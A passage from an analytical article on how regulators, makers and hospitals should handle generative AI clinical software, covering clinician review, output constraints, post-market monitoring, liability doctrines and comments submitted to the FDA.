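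A maker could respond by restricting an LLM until it resembles simpler software, but that also has drawbacks. CTA, a technology industry association, warns that rules written for older devices can force generative AI into "static, deterministic molds" and hold back rapid safety updates. A patient arguably needs a static, deterministic answer for an insulin dose. The objection is stronger for an LLM that explains a diagnosis, where fixed wording could confuse some patients. Slow updates are a problem in either case, because a maker that discovers a flaw in its output screen should fix it quickly. A plan for changes agreed in advance, like UpDoc's, removes some of the delay, but only for the changes it describes.

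### Requiring evidence from use

A third position is that a regulator should accept neither safeguard until there is evidence of how the product performs with its real users. Price comes close to this view. Nobody can tell from the design how many errors clinicians will catch, because that also depends on the hospital, or how many useful answers a constraint will block, because that depends on which patients the hospital treats. Both numbers can change after an update.

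Before selling the software, a maker could mix wrong recommendations with right ones and record which ones clinicians reject. It could also measure how often the output constraints block correct answers. After the sale, reviewers could audit a sample of real cases. The Chamber accepts the need for rigorous evaluation but wants it tied to specific tasks, such as choosing treatment options or recognising an emergency. It objects to broad claims of "competency", which could suggest that software has a general ability it lacks. It also asks the FDA for examples of when running software with its output hidden would provide enough evidence.

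Monitoring is less reliable at clinics that audit few cases. Suppose a clinic uses a product 1,000 times a year and audits 100 of those cases. The software is normally wrong 2% of the time, so the audit finds about two errors. If an update doubles the error rate to 4%, the expected number rises to four, but there is still nearly a one in four chance that the audit will find two or fewer and the clinic will suspect nothing. If 50 such clinics pooled their audits, they would expect about 200 errors instead of 100, and the change would be clear. Price complains in his paper on monitoring that hospitals have no obvious way to share this kind of information.

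Small hospitals also have fewer people to do the work. The American Hospital Association's *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025) responded to an earlier FDA request about measuring how AI devices perform in practice. 24x7 reports that the association asked the FDA not to make monitoring "overly burdensome and resource-intensive" and pointed to disparities in infrastructure and workforce among hospitals. If only large academic centres can monitor a product, a strict rule could keep it from the hospitals with the fewest specialists.

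The association also wanted any new standards to apply only to devices, not to decision support software that the Cures Act excludes. This limit follows the law and spares low-risk tools an unnecessary burden, but nobody would have to collect evidence on the software for which the law relies most heavily on clinician review.

Gathering evidence before sale takes time, and the wait can harm patients. If a product would prevent 20 serious errors a year at a hospital and cause five, a year's delay leads to 15 more serious errors there. If it would prevent five and cause 20, the same delay avoids 15. Nobody knows which case applies until someone has measured the product's effects. Most makers may be unable to prove that their product reduces deaths, since the trial in Kenyan clinics would have needed more than 100,000 patients to do so.

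Accepting more uncertainty before sale and monitoring more closely afterwards would reduce the delay. The FDA has raised this possibility, but Lenz writes that its device centre has been reluctant to do this in practice.

The design of the rules can also affect innovation. The Chamber warns that if a small difference in category brings a large difference in requirements, makers will design around the boundary instead of reducing the risk. For example, a maker might word an insulin instruction more vaguely to move down a category. The Chamber wants requirements to rise gradually with risk, and it wants clear criteria for categorizing products. These aims conflict slightly because clear criteria tend to create sharp boundaries.

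### Who is responsible for harm

Relying on clinician review tends to make clinicians liable for the software's errors. In the United States, this is partly because of the learned intermediary doctrine, which courts developed for prescription drugs. Under this doctrine, a manufacturer must warn the prescribing doctor of a drug's risks but does not have to warn the patient directly. The doctrine assumes that a doctor can apply general warnings to an individual patient and that warning each patient was once impractical.

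Xu argues that the doctrine does not fit LLMs because a developer is better placed than a busy doctor to detect invented citations. Yet in the apixaban example, Xu expects the doctor to bear the main malpractice liability for not checking the citation against the literature.

The law is still changing. In *Himes v. Somatics* (2024), which concerned a medical device without AI, the California Supreme Court kept the doctrine but stopped requiring patients to show that a stronger warning would have changed the doctor's decision. They can instead show that the doctor would have passed the warning on and that a sensible patient would have refused the treatment. Xu notes that this reasoning is awkward to apply to AI advice, because it's unclear who should tell the patient about the software's risks.

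Doctors can face liability whether or not they follow the software's advice. According to HealthExec's summary of an older JAMA analysis by Price and colleagues, a doctor who rejects AI advice to give standard care, hoping to tailor treatment to the patient, is at greater risk of a lawsuit if the patient is harmed. So is a doctor who follows AI advice to depart from standard care. The legally safest course is therefore to give standard care, whatever the software recommends. This protects patients when unusual advice is wrong but discourages doctors from following it when it is right.

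According to Hardian Health, software makers often leave it unclear whether they expect clinicians to rely on the output or to reach their own view first, and clinicians can then be liable for acting on an error. Shefali Patil, a management professor quoted by Medical Economics, says AI is "shifting liability onto physicians" and forcing them to flawlessly interpret a technology that its creators can't fully explain.

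One argument for holding clinicians liable is that it gives them a reason to check the software's output. But this helps only when they have the time and information to find the error. Otherwise they are liable for mistakes they could not have caught, and may respond by rejecting good advice. Holding clinicians liable also gives the software's maker less reason to correct the fault, even though the maker could correct it for every user at once.

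When software relies on output constraints instead, a failure is a fault in the product, for example if a calculator's maximum dose is too high or a lockout does not work. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive expressly applies strict liability to software, including AI, so an injured person does not have to prove that the maker was negligent. Whether software counts as a product for this purpose remains unclear in many US states, according to Xu, and other common-law countries have generally declined to treat it as one without legislation. Complying with the EU AI Act does not settle the question of liability.

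A hospital that writes its own prompts, retrains the LLM or loads it with its own documents may also have changed the product enough to take on some of the liability. For example, a hospital that supplied an outdated gentamicin protocol would have a hard time blaming the maker for the resulting dose.

If a software maker is liable for every wrong dose its product displays but not for correct doses it withholds, it has a financial reason to withhold too many doses. If it raises prices to cover claims, poorer clinics may go without the software.

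Xu proposes that the developer's liability should rise as the software becomes more independent of meaningful human review. At the highest of three levels, the developer would face strict liability. At the middle level, where a clinician approves the output, the developer would share liability if the advice was wrong and potentially harmful, it came with deceptive support such as an invented citation, and the clinician could not feasibly check it. Developers at that level could get some legal protection by disclosing the software's limits, building in safeguards and keeping auditable records.

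The level would depend on how people actually use the software. The suicide-risk chatbot might move to the highest level because clinicians hardly review it, even though they officially oversee it. This would give makers a financial reason to find out whether clinicians review their software. Criterion 4 does not give them one. Xu acknowledges that the proposal is untested. A court would also have to decide after the event what a doctor could feasibly have checked, so neither side could be sure of the outcome.

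The Lancet article excerpted by HIFA proposes moving responsibility from clinicians to the organisations that design and deploy the software. Including deployers makes sense because hospitals decide how many patients a doctor has to see, and the software's maker has little control over whether a clinician gets 30 seconds or five minutes.

### What providers and businesses told the FDA

In October 2026 comments on the FDA's discussion paper, provider groups urged the agency to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices (Vaidya, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, 2026). They argue that makers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools. The hospital association sent its recommendations on the last day of the comment period (AHA News, *AHA details recommendations to FDA on regulatory frameworks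 for GenAI-enabled medical devices*, 2026).

The provider groups have a good case, although their position would move cost and legal risk away from their members. Makers know, or can find out, far more than a doctor about how they configured the software and how it performed in tests, but they know much less about what happens in each hospital. A company can't tell from its own test results that a night nurse has stopped reading the explanations. If the FDA held makers responsible for performance in use, hospitals would have to share data with them and would keep some responsibility for staffing and training.

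The Chamber puts more weight on clinicians. Its comments draw on discussions with device makers, AI developers and health systems. It wants the FDA to judge consequences by the path from the software's output to a clinical action, including how urgent the decision is and "the presence and qualifications of any human reviewer". The Chamber also opposes treating software for patients as riskier by default. It distinguishes between a tool that recommends an immediate change of medication and one that gives a patient information to discuss at a future appointment.

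The contrast is fair, and timing greatly affects whether anyone can catch an error. But a reviewer's presence and qualifications are poor measures of how well they review. A highly qualified dermatologist could approve 200 AI reports in an hour, which is too fast to check them carefully. The FDA could instead give credit for clinician review only when a maker has measured how many errors such reviewers catch.

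The Chamber also wants industry and standards bodies to help the FDA develop the tests. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that the FDA received hundreds of submissions, including some from device makers, patients and providers. Whichever commenters the FDA sides with on evidence, a discussion paper can't change the statutory exclusion, so clinician review will remain part of what exempts software unless Congress changes the law.
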